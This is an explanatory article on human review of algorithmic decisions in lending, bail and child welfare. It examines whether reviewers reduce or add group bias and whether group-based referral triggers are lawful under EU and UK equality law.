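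Reich calls this strategy "affirmative information" and proves that when outcomes are uncertain and one group repays less often, a lender has only two ways to give that group's creditworthy members an equal chance of approval. It can approve the group at a rate above its share of creditworthy people, or it can make more accurate decisions about the group. A protective trigger is an attempt to do the second.

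Reich tested the idea on US Census survey data by predicting whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. A model that used only assets, debt and income was less likely to approve creditworthy people if they had at most a high school education, whatever the cut-off. Reich then gave the model much richer data about this group, including food security and family structure, and kept the same cut-off for everyone. More loans were repaid than when the lender lowered the cut-off for the less educated group. Lowering the cut-off helped the group more at first. But when Reich simulated a lender that adjusted its cut-offs to protect its profits, creditworthy people in both groups had better chances of approval with the richer data at nearly all settings.

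This is good evidence for collecting more information about people for whom a model is inaccurate, but weaker evidence for human review. Reich added survey data, not reviewers, and education is not usually a protected characteristic. An underwriter may learn something new by phoning an applicant about a missed payment, but may not by rereading the same credit report. Reich also found that the method may work less well when a lender approves most applicants, because more information spreads out the group's scores and can push more of the group below a low cut-off.

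A group may also deserve more review because review is more likely to change its members' outcomes. In *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2019) imagine a lender with $2,000 and 13 applicants. Each loan costs $400, and further screening costs $50 per person. Five applicants have full credit histories, and a loan to any of them has an expected social value of $750. The other eight have no formal credit history, and a loan to any of them has an expected value of $500. About half of those eight loans would be worth $1,000 and the rest nothing, and screening would reveal which.

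Without screening, the lender makes five loans to the people with credit histories, for a total value of $3,750. If it spends $400 to screen the other eight people, it can expect to find four good borrowers, lend to them, and produce $4,000. But all five people with credit histories then go without a loan. The lender also needs to know in advance how informative the screening will be. Cai and colleagues suggest it could learn this by screening a small random sample.

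### Who pays for the protection

In the example with 200 second looks, the strongest argument for reviewing only B is that the model wrongly refuses qualified members of B twice as often as those of A. If reviewers are equally good with both groups, reviewing only B lowers its rate of wrong refusals to 6%, close to A's 5%, without increasing the total number of errors.

Reviewing only B harms the 400 wrongly refused members of A, who get no review because of their group. Random selection would have given each of them a one in three chance of review, and reviewers would have reversed about 53 of their refusals. Reviewing only B gives those approvals to members of B instead.

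Whether this is fair depends on whether one compares people before or after the model decides. Beforehand, a qualified member of B is at greater risk of being wrongly refused than a qualified member of A, which is a reason to give B more protection. Afterwards, wrongly refused members of both groups have suffered the same mistake, and those in A can reasonably ask why only those in B get a chance to have it corrected.

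The lender could avoid the choice by paying for 400 more reviews. If it reviewed all 600 wrong refusals and reversed 40%, the wrong-refusal rates would fall to 3% for A and 6% for B. B would do as well as under the group-based trigger, and A would do better. But the gap between the groups would be three percentage points instead of one, so a lender that judged its trigger only by the gap would prefer the group-based trigger, even though it leaves 160 more people wrongly refused.

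*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives a medical example of the same problem. Doctors would miss the same share of diabetes cases among White and Asian patients, 0.7%, if they screened White patients whose estimated risk is above 0.9% and Asian patients whose risk is above 2.5%. But they would then be screening some White patients at relatively low risk while passing over Asian patients at higher risk, which harms people in both groups. Cai and colleagues require the lender to provide each group with a minimum total benefit, rather than equal error rates, and then look for the policy that does the most good overall.

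### What the example leaves out

The lender doesn't know which refused applicants are qualified, so some of its second looks will go to people the model was right to refuse. This can change which group it makes sense to review. Suppose the model also correctly refuses 1,200 unqualified members of A and 800 of B. Then 400 of A's 1,600 refusals are wrong (25%), compared with 200 of B's 1,000 (20%). If reviewers are equally good with both groups, 200 second looks would correct about 20 errors in A and 16 in B, even though the model is twice as likely to refuse a qualified member of B as a qualified member of A.

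Reviewers may also approve some people who then default, which costs the lender money and can leave the borrower in debt. Leaving out unqualified applicants makes extra scrutiny in particular look worse, because its purpose is to catch wrong approvals. If the checks on B stopped enough bad loans, the lender might consider them worthwhile despite the 72 wrong refusals, but those 72 people would still be harmed by a policy that mainly benefits the lender.

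Finally, the error rates don't account for the slower and less consistent process that Sargeant and colleagues describe. Under extra scrutiny, 1,728 qualified members of B would go through this process and receive the same approval the model had already given them.

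## Do human reviewers remove bias or add it?

Some human reviewers have corrected a system's unequal treatment of a group, and others have made it worse. Most of the evidence comes from reviewers who see everyone's cases, rather than cases selected because of a person's protected characteristics.

### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether experienced staff would correct a discriminatory system. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. As a stand-in for a job, each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much of the money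 to send back to the lender. The researchers therefore knew how each applicant had performed as a worker and as a borrower.

They used these results to train a "fair" AI and a "generic" AI for each task. The fair AI graded applicants on age, education, income and interview score. The generic AI also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

Then 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if a person they chose performed well. About a third decided without an AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades, and a third saw the generic AI's. All could see every applicant's gender and nationality. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade.

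The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without an AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but they still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead, and its bias towards Germans also pushed their choices against Italians.

The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. Before the choices began, 60% said they preferred German applicants, although Italian professionals tended to prefer Italian applicants. People who stated a preference chose that type of applicant more often, and the effect was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The AI therefore shifted people's choices without replacing their existing bias. Professionals agreed with the generic AI more often when it favored the type of applicant they preferred,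 but this would have happened even if they had ignored it.

The tasks were highly simplified, since recruiters don't normally choose between two strangers from six facts, and most jobs are not much like adding numbers. The professionals also made little use of the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. In a workplace where staff follow the system more closely, a biased AI could shift outcomes further than it did here.

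### Bail judges in Kentucky

Reviewers can also widen a gap by choosing which recommendations to override. Kentucky has used risk scores for defendants awaiting trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. Judges could override this recommendation if they gave a reason.

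*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studied the results and found that the gap between Black and white defendants grew. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises the findings and gives two reasons. Judges in counties with a larger white population followed the risk score's recommendations more often, and judges overrode the recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

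Differences between counties can produce a large gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 low-risk defendants. In one, 900 are white and 100 are Black, and the judge follows the recommendation 80% of the time. In the other, 500 are white and 500 are Black, and the judge follows it 40% of the time. Across the two counties, 66% of white defendants avoid money bail, compared with 47% of Black defendants. Asking each judge to treat the two groups equally would not close this gap, because each already does.

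The higher override rate for Black defendants is closer to what people usually mean by reviewer bias. It isn't proof of prejudice, because judges also see facts that the score leaves out. But there is separate evidence that judges' decisions produce racial gaps that defendants' conduct does not explain. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges in New York City to estimate how likely Black and white defendants were to reoffend or miss court. They attributed two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions, and found evidence both that judges were racially biased and that they judged people by group averages.

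The median Kentucky judge overrode the default about two-thirds of the time, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), and judges varied greatly. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendation still increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in cases just below the cut-off for high risk. That is a relative increase, so it is compatible with judges rejecting most of the recommendations.

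In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green concludes from Kentucky and other US research that judges often treat Black defendants more punitively than white defendants with the same score. Green also cites 2019 laboratory experiments by Green and Chen in which people showed racial bias in how they used an algorithm's advice. The evidence from Virginia sentencing is weaker. Risk scores did not change racial disparities statewide, although Black defendants' sentences rose relative to white defendants' in the courts that appeared to use the scores most.

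One possible explanation is what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence", in which people accept advice when it fits what they already believe about a group. This would make human review least useful where it matters most, because a reviewer who thinks a group is dishonest would question the system when it clears a member of the group and accept its judgment when it flags one.

### Child welfare workers in Pennsylvania

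The best-known evidence that reviewers can reduce a gap comes from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. When somebody reports that a child may be neglected, county staff decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. It uses county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score is in the highest band, staff investigate by default and need a supervisor's approval not to.

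An investigation puts a family under extra scrutiny, and it can end with a court removing the child from home. It can also protect the child or bring the family help, so a lower rate of investigation is not always better for a group.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with what the tool would have done alone, assuming a rule that every child with a score of 15 or more is investigated. After the county supplied corrected data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis. The table shows the corrected figures, which leave out reports where staff had no choice.

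| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The workers' gap was about 60% smaller than the one the tool alone would have produced, but almost the same as their gap before the tool arrived. The figures therefore show workers resisting a disparity that the tool would have added, but provide little evidence about whether they corrected their own. A cut-off of 15 also makes the tool look worse than most other cut-offs would, although Cheng and colleagues found in the original data that workers produced a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

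The correction also reversed the comparison of accuracy. The tool had seemed 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers, but in the new data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data show which is better. The comparison is difficult partly because an investigation changes what happens to a family, so nobody knows how that family would have fared without one.

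Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed 13 staff to find out how they had narrowed the gap. The staff read the allegation itself, which they believed the tool did not properly take into account. They also thought the tool overrated the risk in families with long records of using public services. One family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times and received a score of 20. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. Black families had more contact with public agencies on average, so workers who discounted these records narrowed the racial gap even if they weren't thinking about race.

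### Catching a faulty score

For about the first year and a half, a fault made the Allegheny tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to test whether workers simply followed the scores.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% of the rest. The investigators' later findings supported these choices. More than half of the investigated families with an understated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in this range.

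Workers were less consistent at correcting the tool when it overstated the risk. They clearly did so only in the highest band, where they investigated 66% of all reports that the tool marked as mandatory but 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were therefore better at spotting children the tool had missed than families it had wrongly flagged. The Dutch parents and students singled out for fraud checks needed reviewers who could spot wrongly flagged cases.

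Catching errors did little to reduce racial disparities either. After the tool came into use, the share of Black children investigated fell slightly and the share of white children investigated rose slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor increased the disparities.

### Where a default narrowed the gap

A longer study of the same county reaches a more favourable conclusion. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 and compares workers who had the tool with workers who didn't. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool. The paper criticises Cheng and colleagues' comparison as purely theoretical because the tool was not designed to operate alone.

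Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about half, or 1.7 points, though the statistical evidence for that estimate is weaker.

Narrowing a gap could harm children if the county stopped investigating families that needed investigating. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore looked at cases the county dismissed but in which a child entered foster care within six months. Such cases became less common for both groups, and so did investigations that found no evidence to support the allegation.

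Most of the improvement came from reports with the highest scores, where investigation was usually the default. The tool cut the gap in this band by 6 points, or 65%, and that reduction lasted, although the overall gap fell sharply in the first year and later widened again. The default limited workers' discretion, and it seems to have done more to narrow the gap than their freedom to disagree with the score. It did so partly by leading to investigations of more white families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of the highest-risk children rose for both groups after the tool arrived, and slightly more for white children.

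Kentucky had a default too, but its judges could override it on their own, and they did this much more often than Allegheny's staff. Kentucky's default was also leniency, which a judge might later be blamed for, while Allegheny's was caution.

A score can also help without a default. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that randomized whether workers saw a risk score for each family. When workers had the score, harm to children and disparities between groups fell, and the workers' discussions shifted towards subjects the tool did not cover. However, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, only 4% of the children in that agency's caseload were Black, so the results on race are based on a small group.

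### Why reviewers help in some places and not others

Differences in information explain a good deal. The Allegheny workers could read the original report and look up the county records, so they had the correct facts even when the tool had miscalculated them. In the hiring and lending experiment, the professionals saw the same six facts that the generic AI used. They could weigh those facts differently, but could add only their own preferences. Reviewers who only reread a model's inputs are unlikely to meet the break-even rule's requirement that they make fewer errors than the model.

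Reviewers also need time to use the information. Judges often set bail within minutes. Allegheny caseworkers gathered information and assessed the risk before they ran the tool, then passed the report to a supervisor. Cheng and colleagues saw them discuss difficult cases over their cubicle walls. These discussions probably gave the caseworkers a chance to notice one another's biases, although nobody measured how often that changed a decision.

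The Allegheny staff had also learned the job without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline staff, reports that less experienced workers follow the tool more closely than senior workers who made decisions before it existed. The study found no sign that experience affected how workers treated children of different races. But if staff can catch faulty scores only because they learned to read the records themselves, an agency may lose that protection as they retire.

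The Allegheny screeners caught errors without feedback, which is often suggested as a remedy. They did not find out what had happened to the families they investigated or dismissed. Reviewers can notice a wrong number by comparing it with the records. Noticing that they have been too suspicious of a group is much harder, because they would need to see the outcomes of many cases, divided by group. Professionals in the hiring and lending experiment complained that they had no way of knowing whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right.

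Accountability does not necessarily make reviewers fairer, because they may respond by avoiding mistakes they could be blamed for. Albright argues that Kentucky's recommendations worked partly by reducing judges' personal liability. If a released defendant committed another offence, a judge who had followed the recommendation could share the blame with its designers. Elections can instead push judges towards detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed. Similarly, a fraud investigator whose managers count missed fraud but not needless checks has little reason to clear people quickly.

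The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after the experiment saw themselves as representing their employer, and when its interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. If a bank wants its underwriters to question a pattern of refusals, it has to tell them that this is part of the job.

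Telling reviewers why a model flagged a case may not help them catch discrimination. Officials who handled the Dutch childcare cases did not know why the model had flagged them, but the professionals in the experiment received both an explanation and a warning and still followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust incorrect recommendations more. The Allegheny tool gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of its inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers not to open the original records.

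An explanation is therefore most useful if the reviewer can act on it. An official who learns that a claimant's nationality raised their score can disregard it only if the agency allows that and the file contains other information for judging the claim.

These comparisons are suggestive rather than conclusive, because Kentucky and Allegheny differ in many ways and no researcher has varied time, information and accountability separately in either place. De-Arteaga and colleagues identified the likely reasons for the workers' success from their data and conversations with staff, and call for controlled studies to test these explanations.

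### Does hiding the characteristic help?

If reviewers treat groups differently, an organisation might try to stop them by removing the protected characteristic from the tool, from the file the reviewer reads, or from both.

Removing a protected characteristic from the tool while the reviewer can still see it can leave more bias in the final decision than keeping it in both. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models a reviewer who has mistaken beliefs about two groups and updates them when a tool supplies new information. Suppose that a reviewer expects men to average 65 on a maths test and women 55, when both groups really average 60. A tool that ignores gender reports an average of 60. The reviewer already expected that average for men and women together, so they have no reason to change either estimate. A tool that reports separate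 averages would show 60 for each group. If the reviewer gave equal weight to the tool and to their earlier belief, they would then predict 62.5 for men and 57.5 for women, and the gap would fall from 10 points to 5.

In the simplest version of the model, let δ be the gap the reviewer expects, Δ the true gap, and w the weight the reviewer gives the tool. With the gender-blind tool, the gap in the reviewer's estimates stays at δ. With the gender-specific tool, it averages (1 − w)δ + wΔ. The weight w grows with the amount of data behind the tool, so with enough data the reviewer's estimates approach the truth.

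Gillis and colleagues tested this by asking people to estimate test-takers' maths scores from their age, gender and education. Participants also saw the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women lower overall, although the women had done better. When it covered only the test-taker's gender, the difference in ratings was indistinguishable from zero. Participants had misunderstood how age and education related to maths performance for each gender, and the separate averages corrected this. They did not seem to be rating women lower than men of the same age and education.

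These results are preliminary and concern a maths test, and the remedy puts gender back into the tool. But the results help explain why nationality bias persisted with the Joint Research Centre's "fair" AI, which ignored nationality while the professionals could still see it.

The alternative is to hide the characteristic from the reviewer. A prosecutor's office could remove names, photographs and physical descriptions from a police report before a lawyer decides whether to bring charges. A child welfare agency could do the same before a panel decides whether to take a child from their home. If the redaction works, the lawyer or the panel can't react to the person's race. But other details in the file, such as an address or a school, often reveal race, and redaction doesn't remove any bias in how the police officer or caseworker described the events.

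Some Allegheny staff thought ignoring race would make this second problem worse. Five caseworkers told Cheng and colleagues that they considered a family's race to allow for bias in the reports and records. One said the county received many reports about African Americans and that "a lot of them are bogus". Another said colour-blind assessment felt like "ignoring the point". A redacted file would stop these workers from discounting reports they suspected were prejudiced, but it would also stop workers who are prejudiced against Black families from acting on that prejudice. Other staff said they did not look at race at all, and Cheng and colleagues could not separate the two approaches to see which produced the smaller gap.

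Redaction is especially difficult with a group-based trigger because the referral itself reveals the group. If a fraud team receives only foreign nationals' applications, its members know the applicants are foreign even if every file omits nationality. The agency could disguise this by adding randomly chosen applications from everyone else. That would require more reviews, but officials could also see how often claims from people outside the group turn out to be wrong, instead of seeing every error come from the same group. A more balanced set of cases might also make them more accurate, as Pesenti and colleagues' results suggest.

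### Should human oversight have to prove itself first?

Green argues that governments have relied on human reviewers without checking whether they can do the job. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require oversight to be "meaningful". Green objects to all of them on the grounds that most research shows people judge algorithmic advice badly, accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. For example, London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed about three times as many as were correct.

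Green believes the greater danger is that the promise of a human check makes a flawed system acceptable. A legislature that would never let a biased algorithm decide on its own may allow it to advise an official. When the system then harms somebody, the agency can blame the official, who had little power over the system's design. Green thinks an agency that wouldn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

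Green would still allow government algorithms and human review, but an agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and present evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves the decisions people make. The agency could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification. Under this rule, the Dutch benefits office would have needed evidence that its officials cleared honest foreign parents as reliably as honest Dutch parents. The fact that an official examined every high-scoring application would not have been enough to defend its use of nationality.

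De-Arteaga and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from Allegheny County. Because every model makes mistakes and any system can develop a fault, they want designers to let staff contradict the system and give them better ways to spot errors. Green acknowledges their finding but treats it as an exception to a larger body of evidence.

An agency required to prove in advance that its reviewers would catch false scores might never be able to. Much of the evidence that people are poor overseers comes from experiments, and a worker may treat an invented call differently from a real allegation of child abuse. But a county could not ethically show its staff false scores about real children to see whether they would notice. De-Arteaga and colleagues could measure how staff responded to such scores only because the tool had already gone wrong.

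Green's demand is easier to meet for the ordinary effects of a system. *Better Together?* shows that an agency can give workers a score for some families and not others, and compare the results by group. Another objection to Green's argument is that the alternative to imperfect oversight of an algorithm is often a person deciding alone. In Allegheny County, the racial gap in investigations was larger before the tool than after it, so an agency that waited for perfect oversight could have kept a worse system in place. A trial also answers this objection, because it compares the new arrangement with the one it would replace.

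A third approach is to monitor the combined system once it is in use. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend clear rules for overriding the AI, reviews of the overrides to detect bias, and regular checks on the final decisions. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that organisations should show reviewers data on their own performance and potential biases. These measures would help an agency that already uses human review, but monitoring finds a problem only after people have gone through the process. If a trigger selects people for extra scrutiny because of their nationality, they bear the delay and suspicion while the agency gathers evidence. This is a strong reason to require a trial before using the trigger on everyone.

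## Is group-based referral lawful under EU and UK equality law?

A trigger that sends people to extra scrutiny because of their ethnicity is almost always unlawful in the EU and the UK. The law is less clear on triggers that use nationality or country of birth. A trigger meant to protect a group must qualify as positive action, which EU and UK law allow within limits to make up for a group's disadvantage.

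Directive 2000/43 is the main EU text on discrimination based on ethnic origin. It covers employment, social security, housing, and goods and services, so it applies to a bank's loans and a benefits office's payments. It does not cover how states admit foreigners, so claimants have to challenge border checks under other rules. Other directives cover sex, but they cover religion, disability and age only in connection with work.

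### Does a referral meet the test of direct discrimination?

The Directive's definition has three elements: less favourable treatment, a comparable situation, and ethnic origin as the ground for the difference.

Extra scrutiny is less favourable treatment in any ordinary sense, because the person waits, answers questions and may lose an approval. In the CHEZ case (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, held that claimants need not show a serious disadvantage or an injury to some other legal right. A Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, and at 1.7 metres elsewhere, because it said people in the district tampered with them. The CJEU treated the stigma of being collectively suspected as part of the harm. The claimant was a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma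 herself, so a fraud trigger that targets a neighbourhood because of its residents' ethnicity could give a claim to everyone who lives there.

A full handover is less favourable for some of the people it covers and more favourable for others. If a bank widens its referral band for one ethnic group, a member of that group with a fairly high score may lose an automatic approval, while one with a fairly low score may avoid an automatic refusal. The legal test compares one person with another, so the bank cannot defend its treatment of the first applicant by showing that the second benefited.

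When only certain groups' refused applications get a second look, refused applicants from other groups are treated less favourably and could bring a discrimination claim.

Two people can be in comparable situations without being identical, but the relevant facts other than ethnicity must be the same. An agency might argue that foreign claimants are not comparable with citizens because more of them submit wrong claims. A bank whose model underrates a minority has a stronger argument, because the same score indicates different creditworthiness in different groups. However, the bank can distinguish two applicants with the same score only by their ethnicity. If a court accepted a group average as a relevant difference, an organisation with good enough statistics could defeat almost any claim of direct discrimination.

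A referral can be discriminatory even if ethnic origin was only one of the reasons for it. In Nagarajan v London Regional Transport (1999), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that it is enough that race significantly influenced the decision. If a scoring system adds points for a protected characteristic to those for other risk signs, and the extra points moved someone over the cut-off for review, then the characteristic influenced the referral, even if its weight was modest.

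A difference in treatment can also be unlawful when nobody intended it. In James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The House of Lords found direct sex discrimination despite the council's benign purpose. On the same reasoning, a system that learns to refer cases by sex because reviewers are better at judging women could be unlawful, even though no designer chose the rule.

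### Why only indirect discrimination can usually be justified

The Directive lets an organisation justify indirect discrimination but makes only narrow exceptions for direct discrimination, such as positive action and jobs for which ethnic origin is a genuine requirement.

The law is stricter on direct discrimination because the discriminator has used the trait itself to decide how to treat someone. Allowing accuracy as a defence would again let people be judged by what is true on average of their group, which the law aims to stop. The CJEU was similarly strict about sex discrimination in Test-Achats (2011), when it struck down an open-ended exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums if statistics supported the difference.

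An organisation can justify a neutral rule that affects some ethnic groups more than others by showing that the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. The law allows this because almost any rule about income, credit history or address has such an effect, and banning them all would leave organisations with few usable rules.

Suppose a bank refers everyone with less than four years of domestic credit history to a loan officer. The rule disproportionately affects ethnic groups with many recent immigrants. Reducing bad loans is a legitimate aim, but the rule is appropriate only if officers judge these files better than the model does, so the break-even comparison of error rates becomes legal evidence. The rule is not necessary if the bank could reduce bad loans just as well by accepting foreign credit records. The Dutch student finance agency could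 hardly have met this test, since it never evaluated whether its three criteria worked.

### A Danish lender's extra identity check

Normally, only indirect discrimination can be justified, so an organisation benefits if a court treats its criterion as neutral. If the court also finds no disadvantage to any ethnic group, the organisation doesn't have to justify the criterion at all. The CJEU reached that result in *Jyske Finans* (2017).

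Ismar Huskic was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1975, moved to Denmark in 1993 and became a Danish citizen in 2000. He and his partner, who was born in Denmark, applied for a loan to buy a used car. The dealer sent their driving licences to the lender, Jyske Finans. The licences showed where they were born but not their nationality. The lender's internal rules required extra identification from anyone born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Jyske Finans therefore asked Huskic, but not his partner, for a copy of a passport or residence permit.

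In this case, a characteristic closely related to ethnic origin triggered extra scrutiny. Denmark's Equal Treatment Board awarded Huskic compensation for indirect discrimination. The district court upheld the award but considered the discrimination direct. On appeal, the High Court of Western Denmark asked the CJEU how to interpret the Directive.

The CJEU found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It said that ethnic origin depends on a combination of factors, such as nationality, religion, language and cultural background. Country of birth might be another, but it cannot establish a person's ethnicity on its own, and a country may contain several ethnic groups. The lender's rule was therefore not directly based on ethnic origin, even if asking for another document counted as unfavourable treatment, which the court left open.

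The CJEU's reasoning on indirect discrimination is harder to accept. Huskic's side argued that ethnic Danes would rarely have to meet the requirement, while members of other groups often would. The CJEU replied that the requirement applied equally to everyone born outside the EU and EFTA, and that a claimant must show a disadvantage to people of a particular ethnic origin. It required a concrete comparison, and did not accept that a rule generally more likely to affect some ethnicities than others was enough. On this reasoning, a trigger may be less open to legal challenge if it disadvantages twenty ethnic groups than if it disadvantages one.

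The lender said it was following anti-money-laundering rules. The CJEU found no difference of treatment based on ethnicity, so it did not consider whether those rules justified the check.

### The Slagelse judgment

Eight years later, the CJEU returned to the question in *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab, Afdeling Schackenborgvænge* (2025), usually called *Slagelse*. A Grand Chamber of fifteen judges decided the case, whereas five judges had decided *Jyske Finans*.

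Danish law selects public housing areas for redevelopment much as a trigger selects cases for review. An area is a "transformation area" if, for five years, it has met at least two of four criteria on employment, crime, education and income, and more than half its residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". In one of the areas in dispute, the share was 55.6%. The landlord and the municipality must plan to reduce public family housing to at most 40% of the homes by 2030, for example by demolishing or selling homes. Some tenants lose their leases. Landlords and municipalities do not have to make these plans for areas with similar social problems but fewer non-Western residents.

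The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), explains that an increased risk of losing a lease early can be less favourable treatment. De Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, point out that the risk does not have to materialise. They add that tenants who are not immigrants can also have a claim, as in CHEZ, because they face the same risk as their neighbours.

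If an increased risk is enough, a lender that sends only one group's approved applicants to extra scrutiny treats all of them less favourably, even those who keep their approvals, because each faces a risk of being wrongly refused that other groups' applicants do not. A national court might limit this reasoning to grave risks, because losing a home is much more serious than waiting for a loan and the CJEU stressed the fundamental right to respect for the home. But CHEZ set no minimum level of seriousness.

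Atalay (2026), in *When Context Disappears*, criticises the CJEU for treating the threat to people's homes and the stigma of the official labels as separate harms, although the law used the stigma to justify the evictions. Similarly, a family that an agency selects as suspicious for a fraud check bears the delay and the suspicion together, and a court that assessed these harms separately could underestimate both.

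The CJEU also relaxed its approach to ethnic origin. A criterion that covers several ethnic origins can still be directly linked to ethnicity, and a disadvantage can count as indirect discrimination even if it falls on more than one ethnic group. National courts may look at the background to a rule, including the documents lawmakers prepared. In its 2018 policy paper, for example, the Danish government had blamed "parallel societies" on people with a non-Western background. For a fraud trigger, the equivalent evidence might be an email in which the team explains why it wants country of birth in the model.

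If a court finds only indirect discrimination, it has to ask whether the measure pursues its aim consistently. The CJEU doubted that the Danish law did, because the law left out areas that differed only in their share of non-Western residents. The same doubt would arise if an agency said it wanted to reduce errors in benefit claims but checked only foreigners, when citizens made most of the errors.

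### What is left of Jyske Finans

The CJEU still holds that nationality or country of birth alone cannot establish ethnic origin, but it has dropped the idea that only members of a single ethnic group can complain of a disadvantage.

The Danish category met the first requirement because, as de Vries and Ganty explain, it combines a person's country of birth with their parents' countries of birth and nationalities, and with an official list of Western countries. This gives anyone designing a trigger an odd incentive to use a single factor. A rule that refers everyone born outside the EU uses only one, and is probably still not direct discrimination under the Directive. Adding parents' birthplaces and a list of suspect countries makes the rule look much more like a classification by ethnicity, even though the simpler rule may affect more people. De Vries and Ganty call this a loophole, and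 argue that in practice a single feature, such as a surname or skin colour, is often the whole reason for racial discrimination.

Huskic would have a better indirect discrimination case today. He could argue that the lender's rule disadvantages people of several non-European ethnic origins, and the lender could no longer respond that these people do not form one group. He would still need evidence of who was affected, such as referral rates by ethnicity, because the CJEU does not allow courts to infer ethnicity from birthplace alone. If he produced that evidence, the lender would have to justify its check under the money laundering rules, a question the CJEU left unanswered in 2017.

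### The Danish Supreme Court's answer

On 23 November 2026, Denmark's Supreme Court (Højesteret) decided seven cases brought by tenants from Nøjsomhed, a public housing area in Helsingør. These cases were separate from those the Eastern High Court had referred to the CJEU, but involved the same category of residents.

Nøjsomhed had been on the government's list of "ghettos" since 2018. B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026) reports that the housing association, Boliggården, adopted a plan to get the area off the list and, in January 2020, told the tenants of seven stairwells that they would have to move. Boliggården ended 91 leases, according to *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

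The tenants lost, and Højesteret's *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026) states that using the category "immigrants and descendants from non-Western countries" was neither direct nor indirect discrimination. According to the Jerusalem Post, the judges considered the category neutral and not a measure of ethnic origin. They said that even if the association had aimed to reduce the share of non-Western residents to 50%, this would not have been direct discrimination, because the criterion itself was lawful.

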